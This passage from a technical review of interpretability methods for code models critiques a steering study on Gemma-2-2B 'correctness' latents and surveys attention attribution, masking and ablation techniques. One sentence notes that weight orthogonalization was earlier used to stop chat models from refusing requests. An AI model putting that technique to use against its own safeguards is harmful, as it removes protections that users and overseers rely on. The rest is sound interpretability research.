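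A control could settle this, but Tahimic and Cheng report attention only for the two chosen latents, although they had a control latent, L1-4801, for their other experiments. Repeating the measurement with perhaps 20 random latents from layer 16, at a strength of 29, would show how often attention to the tests rises by 14.60 points or more by chance.

Ferrando and colleagues used such controls when they studied attention to entity names. They identified heads that copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, including head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Without any steering, these heads attended more to entities the model could recall facts about. The researchers suspected that their entity latents caused this through the keys, so they added a latent's direction only at the last token of the name and measured attention from the end of the prompt to the name in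 later heads.

The latent for unknown entities lowered this attention even when the model knew the entity, and the latent for known entities raised it. For comparison, they also steered with a random vector of the same length and with a random latent. Their result is easier to interpret because they steered at one position and read from another, the heads come after the latent, and the direction of the change matches a difference that exists without steering.

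Their focus on individual heads also avoids two problems with summing attention across heads. If one head places 95% of its attention on the start marker and another places only 20%, the first contributes 0.05 to the total for the three parts and the second contributes 0.80, so the second head determines 94% of the combined shares. Opposite changes can also cancel. If one head shifts attention toward the tests and another shifts the same amount away, the sum doesn't change. Reporting the 72 later heads separately would avoid both problems, but with so many heads, the largest change needs to be compared with the largest change under random latents.

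### What an attention weight leaves out

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. One objection is that a weight alone doesn't measure how much a head copies from a position, because value vectors differ in length. If the start marker has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5, it contributes a vector of length 0.4. A token in a test case with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 6 contributes a vector of length 1.2, three times as long. The calculation should use the value vectors after they are multiplied by W_O.

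Another objection is that different attention weights can produce the same output. All three tests in an MBPP prompt contain the function's name, so a head that copies the name can take it from any of them. Defenders of attention reply that the actual weights still matter, because the head had to attend to one of the tests and a trained model may never produce the alternative weights. For a latent, researchers can avoid much of this dispute by steering as before while holding the attention weights at their unsteered values. If the program still changes in the same way, the shift in attention wasn't necessary for the change.

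A head that attends to a position may also be picking up information from earlier text. The description comes before the tests, so by layer 16 the residual stream at a test case can contain information that heads in earlier layers copied from the description. Information can't move from the tests back to the description. Attention to the tests can therefore deliver information from either part, and a shift toward them doesn't mean that the model relies less on the description.

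*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of measuring which words matter to a code model. Two programmers marked the important words in 1,138 task descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP, on average about 7 of the 30 words in a description. Kou and colleagues then ranked the words by their importance to each of six models, using up to twelve methods. Six of the methods use attention weights. The others either use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's embedding, or change the words and observe the output.

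| Method | F1 with the programmers' words, top five tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (six versions) | 24–33% |
| Gradients (four versions) | 38% |
| Deleting words | 31% |
| Replacing words | 46% |

These figures are averages over the five open models. The choice of layer made a large difference. In CodeGen-2.7B, first-layer attention had an F1 of 9% and last-layer attention had 27% to 29%, so a result from one layer may not hold for others.

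A low score doesn't prove that a method describes the model badly, because the model may rely on different words than a programmer does. In a survey of 22 students, participants preferred the explanations based on deleting words, even though that method agreed less with the programmers' labels than gradients did. More importantly here, the methods select different words for the same models, so attention weights can't be assumed to show the effect of changing a word.

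### Whether attention predicts correct code

Correct-steering repaired about 11 programs and broke about 17. If attending to the tests made programs succeed, a latent that increases this attention should repair more programs than it breaks. The average attention gain of 14.60 points includes both repaired and broken programs, so it can't show that attention to the tests caused the repairs. Tahimic and Cheng could compare the gain for repaired, broken and unchanged programs. They could also check, without steering, whether the model attends more to the tests on problems it solves than on those it fails.

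Kou and colleagues looked for links between attention and errors in 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen-2.7B and 39 from GPT-4. They report that attention could explain 57 of the errors, or 27%. For instance, CodeGen-2.7B had to write a program that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but its program required at least one "b". None of the most important tokens came from the phrase "followed by zero or more".

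In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the model attended to the right word but misinterpreted it. When asked for the nth Bell number, it focused on "bell" but calculated a factorial. Only 32 errors, or 15% of the total, involved missing attention. Kou and colleagues measured attention here by replacing words, not from the weights, and they didn't examine how often correct programs show the same gaps. For GPT-4, they could explain only 3 of 39 errors.

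Katzy and colleagues compared correct and incorrect outputs from three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on the task of filling in missing code in Java files. They represented each head's attention as a 256 × 256 image showing which tokens attended to which. Their vision model, AP-MAE, learned to reconstruct these images with half of each one hidden, and so learned to summarize an image in 512 numbers.

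They then grouped each head's summaries into clusters of similar patterns. A classifier based on decision trees used only each head's cluster to predict whether the model's next token would be correct. The number of heads ranged from 720 in the smallest model to 1,920 in the largest. The model was correct on half of the examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 60% of the time for variable names, Boolean values and strings, and just over 70% of the time for the end of a line in the largest model.

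Attention patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, though not much for most tasks. Most of it came from a few heads, which differed between tasks, and this is another reason not to add up all the heads in a layer. As with the correctness latents, the prediction may only reflect how difficult the code is, which simple properties of the text might predict just as well.

Katzy and colleagues also tested whether the informative heads affect the output. They ranked heads by how much their patterns pushed the classifier toward "correct" or "incorrect", then set the output of a growing number of them to zero on 1,000 predictions that were originally right and 1,000 that were wrong. For the end of a line, removing a few heads increased the number of correct predictions by up to 271, or 13.6% of the total.

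This happened with heads from both ends of the ranking. If a pattern associated with correct predictions helped to cause them, removing its head should have reduced accuracy. Removing several hundred heads from either end made every originally correct prediction wrong, while removing random heads reduced accuracy more gradually. The selected heads clearly matter to the model, but their association with correctness didn't predict whether removing them would help or hurt. Removing a head also removed everything it copied, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of where the heads attended.

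### Changing the tests

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses the tests is to change them. But in Tahimic and Cheng's prompts, the tests may also be the only source of the function's name. In the minimum-cost path problem, for example, `min_cost` appears only in the `assert` statements, so a program that defines `minimum_cost_path` instead fails every test, even if its algorithm is correct. The model could therefore need to attend to the tests just to get the name, even if it doesn't use the expected results. Adding the line `def min_cost(cost, m, n):` to the end of the prompt would remove this dependence. The need for the name can't fully explain the repair of `char_frequency`, because that program had the right name before steering.

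In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models the function's interface in every prompt and varied only the examples. They used 378 problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more extensive tests, and checked each program on inputs the model hadn't seen.

| Pass rate on MBPP+ | Description only | With inputs | With inputs and correct outputs | With inputs and wrong outputs |
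|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.3% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.2% | 68.6% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |

Correct tests raised the pass rate by 7 to 10 points, so all five models use them. But the models solved most problems without any tests, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that success depends on tests rather than descriptions. On harder problems from LiveCodeBench, the effect of correct tests was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In earlier runs, Liang and colleagues gave the model only the tests, without the description. This changed the model's state at the end of the prompt more than adding tests to the description had, but it made the programs less accurate, so a large internal change doesn't imply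 a benefit.

Pass rates still don't show whether a model follows the rule that the tests express or just benefits from seeing the input format. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote descriptions that allow two rules. "Remove duplicates from a list", for example, doesn't specify an order. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one version of the prompt lists the expected output as `[3, 1, 2]`, in the original order, and the other lists it as `[1, 2, 3]`, in sorted order. A model passes only if it writes a program for each rule and both work on new inputs.

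Across 120 such pairs, the models switched rules in 11.1% to 65.8% of cases. The two largest models implemented every rule when the description stated it, so they failed because they did not adopt the rule in the tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B followed the first rule in 65% of cases even when the tests required the second.

The same design could test L16-11225. A researcher would run both versions of each prompt in Gemma-2-2B without steering, while steering with the latent's direction, and while steering with random latents at the same strength. If the latent makes the model use the tests more, it should increase the switching rate more than the random latents do. A model this small may rarely switch. In that case, the researcher could compare logits at the token where the two programs diverge, such as `sorted` versus the start of a loop, and measure whether steering makes them depend more on the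 expected outputs.

Masking can then show whether attention is responsible. Setting the attention scores for all test tokens to minus infinity gives them a weight of zero after the softmax. The mask has to apply at the end of the prompt and at every token of the new program, because all of these positions can attend to the tests directly. It also has to start at layer 17, so that the model has the same information as before when the latent becomes active. By then the initiator's tokens may already contain information from the tests, which the mask can't remove. If steering still repairs `char_frequency` with the mask in place, the repair doesn't require later heads to attend to the tests. If the repair disappears, masking an equal number of description tokens instead would show whether it depends on the tests specifically or fails whenever that much of the prompt is masked.

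## Tracing an attention score to pairs of latents

Masking the test cases can show whether a repair depends on attention to them, but not why a head attends to them. To find out why, a researcher can split the head's attention score on a real prompt into contributions from pairs of latents. Pair scores computed from the weights cover every pair that could change the score, including many that never occur together. On a given prompt, the researcher also knows which latents are active at the two positions and how strongly, so the same multiplication gives each pair's actual contribution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed this method, which they call QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

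### Multiplying out the score

Each query and key is a sum of contributions from the active latents, the autoencoder's bias and its error. Their dot product pairs every part of the query with every part of the key:

| | Key-side latents | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-side latents | attention that depends on what is active at both positions | the same for every key | unexplained |
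| Query-side bias | a constant preference for keys with certain latents | the same for every key | unexplained |
| Query-side error | unexplained | the same for every key | unexplained |

On a real prompt, the researcher can hold the normalization at its actual value and apply the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The terms then add up exactly to the score before Gemma 2 compresses large scores. Because of normalization and rotation, the terms with the key-side bias are only approximately the same for every key. The part that is the same for every key does not affect the softmax's output.

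Suppose two latents are active at the query position, with activations of 2 and 1, and two at the key position, with activations of 3 and 1. Their pair scores are 0.5, −0.2, 0 and 1.0. Leaving out the bias and error, the terms are:

| | Key latent A (activation 3) | Key latent B (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query latent A (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| Query latent B (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |

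The score is 3.6. If the head can attend to only one other position, and that position scores 2.6, the first position gets 73% of the attention. Without the largest term, its score would be 0.6 and it would get 12%.

However, the largest term isn't always the reason for the attention. Key latent A might be just as active at the rival position, so that the rival's score of 2.6 also includes a term of 3.0. Removing the latent from both positions lowers their scores to 0.6 and −0.4, but the first position still gets 73% of the attention, so its lead comes from the remaining terms. To find those terms, a researcher should subtract the rival's terms from the position's own and rank the differences. Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they still have to look through the rivals by hand to find the terms that matter.

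The lists are also long. With 100 active latents at each position, a single head has 10,000 latent pairs for each token it can attend to. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and label each latent with its description. The top ten terms may look coherent but account for little of the score, so it helps to report their share of it.

### What the head carries

A QK attribution explains why a head attends to a position, and says nothing about what the head copies from there. A head that attends to a test case could copy the function's name, an expected output or almost nothing. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate *head loadings*. For a source latent at one position and a target latent in the next layer at another, the loading of head h is

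loading = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target latents, v_s and v_t are their decoder directions, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The part in parentheses measures how much of the target's direction the head would write if it read the source's direction.

Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and the target an activation of 2. One head gives the source's position 70% of its attention, but its matrices convert little of the source into the target (0.02), so its loading is 3 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.084. Another head gives the position only 10% of its attention but converts much more (0.5), so its loading is 0.3. The second head accounts for 78% of their combined loading, despite its lower attention weight.

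The formula works only between adjacent layers. Over three layers with eight heads each, information can pass through any one of the heads in each layer or stay in the residual stream, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 routes, not counting the different token positions it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder latents at every layer, so that each link crosses one attention block. With this approach, however, links through MLPs hold only for small changes on the prompt being analyzed.

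Because head loadings use the target's decoder direction, a large loading doesn't prove that the head activated the target. Direct feature attribution, which Kissane and colleagues developed for autoencoders on attention outputs, uses the encoder direction instead. Besides dividing a latent's input among heads, it can divide that input among earlier tokens:

contribution of position p = sum over heads of attention_h(p) × (w_h · value_h(p))

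Here w_h is the head's section of the encoder direction, and value_h(p) is the head's value vector at position p. One of their latents promotes "board" when "black" recurs in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. The largest contribution to this latent should come from the earlier "board".

This calculation explains what activated a latent but takes the attention weights as given. It also needs adapting for a latent like L16-11225, whose autoencoder decomposes the residual stream. A researcher could multiply the latent's encoder direction by what each head in layer 16 copied from each token, but this would miss everything that earlier layers had written at the same position.

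A head can attend to a token for one reason and copy unrelated information from it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a poem, where a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair in the attention score joins a query-side latent for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side latent for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head attends because of the rhyme, but it copies only the information that the token is a line break, which pushes the model toward writing another one.

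### Induction, multiple choice and a check for consistency

Kamath and colleagues first studied the "Aunt Sally" case, in which the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". Without attributions for attention, their graphs could show only that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it.

The process has two steps. At the first "Sally", query-side latents for first names match key-side latents for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", and heads copy the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because its latents mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

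To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the latents for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still copy the same latents through their values, so the result is evidence about attention specifically. Setting the latents to zero everywhere would have mixed the effects of changing attention with those of changing the copied values.

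Even in a short prompt, an attention score can come from several independent pairs of latents. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", latents for "Mary" match latents for the token after "Mary", while latents for aunts' names match each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, and naming the mechanism after only the largest pair would leave out half of it.

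In the multiple-choice case, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labeled A to C. The important heads attend to "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Latents for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. To test this account, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" latents on option B, with or without adding them to A or C, and recorded how the model's answer changed.

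This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it marks an option as correct. The "correct answer" latents seem to combine latents for 1945 with latents for the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this further because the inputs from other tokens passed through error terms. An account of a "correct program" latent could have the same gap.

Their third case is closer to code correctness. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar latents on "banana" contribute to the judgment in both prompts, but different heads carry them. Yellow and banana raise the attention scores of "concordance heads" and lower those of "discordance heads", while red and banana do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues lowered a "yellow" latent and raised a "red" one in the heads' queries, the answer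 changed from yes to no.

The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by recognizing numbers that are 5 apart. There was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. A code model might similarly check whether a return value is the right kind of object for a test without working out what the program returns. Latents linked to correctness could then reflect plausibility, and a program with a wrong boundary can easily look plausible.

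### Naming a head from one benchmark

HeadVis is a tool for studying what a head does across a broad collection of text. Luger and colleagues used it to revisit a head that earlier work had described as measuring line width. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also has two unrelated functions. It connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776".

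On Python exercises, the same head would mostly act on line breaks and pieces of long variable names. A researcher who looked only at the line breaks might call it a "statement boundary head" and expect it to do nothing where there is no line break. The name would fit those examples, but removing the head could also make the model misspell variable names.

In prompts containing years, the attributions pair a key-side latent for "1" with a query-side latent for the other three digits. This pairing fits any year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. This limit had not appeared in the attributions or the attention patterns. Attributions describe one example at a time, so researchers need to vary the input systematically to establish a rule that covers new inputs.

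A head's name can also be too narrow. The head that selects multiple-choice answers had no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples in general text. In other text, such as dialogues and sentiment labels, it seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with positions where the model is about to repeat such content. Latents that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, including "correct answer", become similar when Luger and colleagues project them through this head's key weights. They suspect that the head has one general function, but they haven't found a description precise enough to test. A "test-case head" in a code model might likewise attend to anything that specifies the expected output.

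Kissane and colleagues found both kinds of problem in GPT-2 Small. Head 2 in layer 10 copies digits and completes URLs, and removing it hurt each task more than removing any other head in that layer. In layer 5, two heads both continue repeated sequences, so a benchmark with long repetitions would make them look alike. When the researchers changed the repeated text so that only the last token matched, head 1's average attention to the expected continuation fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43. This difference would matter in code, which repeats both single names and whole calls.

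The tokens can also be misleading. Another head that Luger and colleagues examined attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The strongest pair was a latent for Ivory Coast and a latent for Zambia, which was active on the "a". An earlier head had attended from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the Zambia latent to the "a" position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median attention was 0.27.

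Part of what the head does seems to be attending when two places don't belong together. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign, the country attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. However, inspecting the "a" token alone could not have revealed why it attracted attention. A bracket or comma in an `assert` statement may similarly attract attention because of what an earlier head has stored there.

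### Predicting correctness from the shape of the graph

*CodeCircuit* uses attribution graphs to classify code without explaining each mechanism. Gemma-2-2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, wrote solutions to MBPP problems in Python and to translated versions in Java and C++. For each line, *CodeCircuit* builds a graph using transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse latents. It summarizes each graph as a list of numbers, including how many latents were active, how much influence passed through error terms, how densely the parts were connected, and how confident the model was in its next token. A classifier based on decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the line is correct.

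| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,447 | 3,126 | 3,423 |
| Share labeled incorrect | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| AUROC, trained on the same language | 0.799 | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| Best AUROC, trained on another language | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.593 |
| Best AUROC of the other methods | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |

Within one language, the graphs clearly do better than the other methods, which use the model's output probabilities or the path of its internal states. Most of this advantage disappears when a classifier trained on one language is applied to another, although the paper claims that the signals are robust across languages. A classifier trained on Java does barely better on C++ than the best alternative. Even for Python, catching 95% of incorrect lines means wrongly flagging 78% of the correct ones.

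A larger problem is that the labels depend on a line's position in the program. GPT-4o labeled the lines without running the program. It was instructed to mark a line as wrong if it violated the task, and then to mark every later line as wrong too. Apart from syntax errors, the lines marked wrong are therefore always the last ones in the program. A classifier that can use a line's position has a considerable advantage, even if it has no information about the program's logic.

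The graphs contain information about the number of tokens so far, because each additional token brings more active latents. The total number of active latents differed between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.64. Part of the difference may well come from the content of the code, but checking this requires a comparison with a classifier that uses only the line number and the number of tokens so far. The same comparison is needed for the reported rise in AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grow from 10 to 30 lines, which the researchers attribute to richer internal activity.

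The graphs also hold attention fixed. If the model writes a wrong line because a head attended to the wrong variable, the graph shows the resulting connections but not why the head attended to that variable.

The researchers also intervened on a binary search in which the model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an infinite loop. When they suppressed a latent that they interpret as "greedy matching", the model wrote `high = mid - 1` instead. The paper mentions other repairs from amplifying latents but gives no success rate, no control latent and no count of correct programs that the same change would break. The example shows that a single latent can affect the line, but not that the shape of the graph reflects correctness.

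### Missing latents and compensating heads

A QK attribution can only identify properties that the autoencoder has learned. Anything else ends up in the error terms or spread across latents with other labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested which properties autoencoders learn, using sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to identify which of two people receives something. They knew which attributes of the sentence mattered, such as the two names and their order. When two relevant attributes differed even slightly in magnitude, their autoencoders tended to learn only the larger one. In a code model, a weakly represented property such as "expected output" could guide a head's attention without appearing in the attribution.

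A direct check is to replace the residual stream at the query position with the autoencoder's reconstruction, for this head only, and recalculate the head's attention. If the head now attends elsewhere, the query-side latents can't explain where it originally attended. On the key side, the same check has to cover every position the head can attend to.

Interventions have a different weakness, which is that other heads may compensate for the ones a researcher changes. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads did this in the induction case, and that this is why they had to change so many. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. A head may therefore matter even if changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Researchers can measure a head's own contribution by holding the other heads fixed, or test whether the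 model depends on that head by letting the others respond.

### Methods that need no autoencoder

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the limits of an autoencoder by taking directions from the attention head itself. It applies a singular value decomposition to the product of the head's query and key matrices. This splits the head's attention score into separate channels, each with one direction on the query side and another on the key side. A "signal" is the part of a single earlier head's or MLP's output that lies along one of these directions.

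ACC++ ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it increases attention to the position relative to other positions. It then removes the top signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, and it also accounts for rotation. On the task of identifying a recipient, the resulting circuits in Gemma-2-2B averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version.

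Even with this reduction, many signals are hard to name. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fit the contexts where the signal was strongest better than it fit random ones. By that criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The method can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but can't trace what caused the MLP to write it. Its threshold also depends on a rule of thumb.

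The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) can locate a feature the researcher has already chosen in a head's queries and keys. To locate a "same variable" feature in code, for example, the researcher would pair the query at each use of a variable with the key at that variable's assignment, and then with the key at another variable's assignment. For each pair, multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of the key gives a matrix. Subtracting the average matrix for mismatched pairs from the average for matching pairs isolates what depends on the match, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. A singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the feature's directions in the queries and keys.

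Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct with prompts that place objects in labeled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. In the heads they studied, the order in which an object appeared took up two or three dimensions and its identity nine or ten. Swapping both parts between two keys moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. The method also measures how much of each score the chosen features leave unexplained, but it can't identify features that researchers didn't think to test.

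In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model so that it has fewer attention connections to explain. They give every connection between two tokens a gate that can close it completely, then train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25.

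On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 to find which heads carried the links between latents. Covering 90% of a link took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the retrained model than in the original.

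These simpler circuits come from the retrained model, and the original may work differently. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five late heads account for most of the link from "large" to "small" after retraining, compared with more than forty before. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with a similar example from Kamath and colleagues, in which a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit". Both models use latents for "opposite", but these act through the query in Claude 3.5 Haiku and mainly through the key in the retrained GPT-2.

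### A proposed analysis of attention to the test cases

Tahimic and Cheng found that steering with L16-11225 increased attention to the test cases, but they didn't decompose any scores. The following experiment is a proposal for doing so.

The researcher would add 29 times the latent's decoder direction at the end of layer 16, only at the last prompt token, and examine the eight heads of layer 17. Adding the vector at every token would complicate the result, because it would also change the keys and create a large term pairing the latent with itself. When only the query changes, each new term pairs L16-11225 with something at an earlier token. The vector also slightly rescales the rest of the query, an effect the researcher can calculate separately.

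For each head whose attention to the tests rises, the researcher would subtract the average terms for description tokens from those for test tokens. If the largest differences involve latents for the function's name, steering may mainly help the model find what to call the function. Differences in latents for expected outputs would be consistent with the model using the examples. If the latents are for brackets or line breaks, the researcher would need to check what earlier heads had stored at those tokens. Head loadings would then show which information the heads carry to the end of the prompt.

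To test the result, the researcher would lower the identified latents at the test tokens, only in the keys of those heads, and see whether the gain in attention disappears. Two controls would be to lower other latents with similar activations at the same tokens and to steer with random latents from layer 16. Repeating the test with the remaining heads held fixed would show whether those heads had compensated for the change.

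The terms also need to be measured without steering. They are proportional to the latent's activation, so if L16-11225 normally reaches 3 at the end of a prompt, its terms would be only about a tenth as large as they are under steering, where its activation is 29. If a head's attention shifts only when scores differ by several points, the latent might then have little effect on it in ordinary use, even if the effect under steering is strong.

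## Testing an explanation by adding or removing the latent

Researchers can test a claim about a latent by changing the latent and having the model write its programs again. For example, if L16-11225 makes Gemma-2-2B use the test cases, adding it should repair programs that ignored them, and removing it should break programs that relied on them. The three common ways to change a latent support different conclusions.

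### Steering, ablation and weight orthogonalization

Steering adds a multiple α of the latent's decoder direction d to the residual stream:

x_steered = x + αd

Ablation subtracts what the latent contributes at its actual activation f:

x_ablated = x − fd

Weight orthogonalization removes everything the stream contains along d, whichever part of the model wrote it. The researcher edits every matrix W that writes to the stream:

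W_new = W − d(dᵀW)

dᵀW is the amount W writes along d for each input, so the edited matrix can no longer write along d. Gemma-2-2B has 53 such matrices: the embedding, and one for each of the 26 attention blocks and 26 MLPs. Tahimic and Cheng took the technique from Arditi and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to stop chat models from refusing requests.

If the stream is (3, 4, 1) and a latent has direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of 2, the stream's component along d is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This is more than the latent's activation because other latents, the bias and the error can also point partly along d.

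| | Stream afterwards | Component along d |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 3.5 | (5.1, 6.8, 1) | 8.5 |
| Ablation | (1.8, 2.4, 1) | 3 |
| Orthogonalization | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Steering can show that a push along d is enough to produce some effect. But it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latent this way, because steering also acts on prompts where the latent would have been inactive, and often at strengths the latent never reaches by itself.

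Ablation comes closest to testing the latent's normal role, because it changes nothing where the latent is inactive. The latent may still matter even if ablating it doesn't change the output, since other parts of the model can compensate.

Orthogonalization tests whether the model depends on the direction d, which is a broader test than whether it depends on the latent. The edit applies at every token and in every layer, including the 16 layers before the one where L16-11225 is computed. It also changes every other latent whose decoder direction overlaps with d.

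In Gemma 2, the edit may not remove the direction completely. The model normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the learned scales in this normalization can bring the direction back. For example, the output (0.8, −0.6, 0) has no component along (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the scales are 2, 1 and 1, the output becomes (1.6, −0.6, 0), which has a component of 0.48 along that direction. Subtracting the component after the normalization, while the model runs, avoids this problem.

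### An early case from Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes a "code error" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on misspelled variable names, divisions by zero and other bugs in several programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers strongly increased its activation on a correct program, the model predicted an error message that the program wouldn't have produced. When they pushed the activation far below zero on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. When they added a prompt for new code at the end in the same setup, the model rewrote the program without the bug.

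These were demonstrations on individual prompts, and the researchers noted that the rewriting depended on the details of the prompt. Still, the texts that activated the latent and the effects of steering it in both directions all fit one label. The latent could also respond to a bug already in the text, whereas Tahimic and Cheng measured their latents before the program existed, when there was no bug to respond to. Unlike the earlier study, theirs counts how many programs the intervention repaired and how many it broke.

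### Programs repaired and programs broken

Tahimic and Cheng used steering and orthogonalization, but not ablation. The counts below use the reconstructed test set of 116 passing and 272 failing programs. L1-4801 is their control latent, which they chose because it didn't distinguish passing from failing programs.

| Intervention | Failing programs repaired | Passing programs broken |
|---|---|---|
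| Steering with L16-11225, strength 29 | 11 (4.04%) | 17 (14.66%) |
| Orthogonalizing L16-11225 | – | 97 (83.62%) |
| Orthogonalizing L25-2853 | 6 (2.2%) | – |
| Orthogonalizing L1-4801 (control) | 15 (5.5%) | 22 (18.97%) |

Steering with L16-11225, the "correct-steering" latent, reduced the number of passing programs from 116 to 110. Steering only on predicted failures could avoid this loss, but even perfect predictions would raise the pass rate only from 29.9% to 32.7%, because steering repaired just 11 programs.

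A perfect predictor would also allow simpler repairs, such as having the model try again at a higher temperature. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compares another repair method with fresh attempts and with edits at a placebo location. Steering experiments should use the same controls, since a model that gets a second try will solve some problems by luck.

The "incorrect-steering" latent, L25-2853, fails both the steering test and the removal test. Steering with it filled programs with eights, and removing its direction repaired fewer programs than removing the control direction did.

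The control's results are also a problem for the "correct" latent. Removing a supposedly irrelevant direction repaired 15 programs and broke 22, a net loss of 7. Steering with L16-11225 repaired 11 and broke 17, a net loss of 6. The two interventions are too different to compare formally, but the similarity suggests that a general disturbance could produce the steering result. At temperature 0, a small change in the logits can replace one token with another that was almost as likely, and the rest of the program can then change too. Some of the new programs will pass where the old ones failed.

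The same latent at the same strength repaired 2.93% of failing programs (about 7 of 239) in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that the correctness mechanism survives instruction tuning. But if any disturbance repairs a few programs, the result would be the same without such a mechanism.

The orthogonalization result for L16-11225 is much stronger evidence. Removing the latent's direction broke 97 passing programs, while removing the control direction broke 22. Gemma-2-2B clearly relies on something along this direction to write passing programs, but it has not yet been shown what that is.

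### The baseline, the control and the strength

Tahimic and Cheng tested the repairs against two alternatives. The first was a baseline without steering, to which they assigned a repair rate of zero because the model writes the same program every time. If the rate is exactly zero, any repair has a probability of zero, so a single repaired program would make a binomial test significant at any level. The test confirms only that steering changed some outputs.

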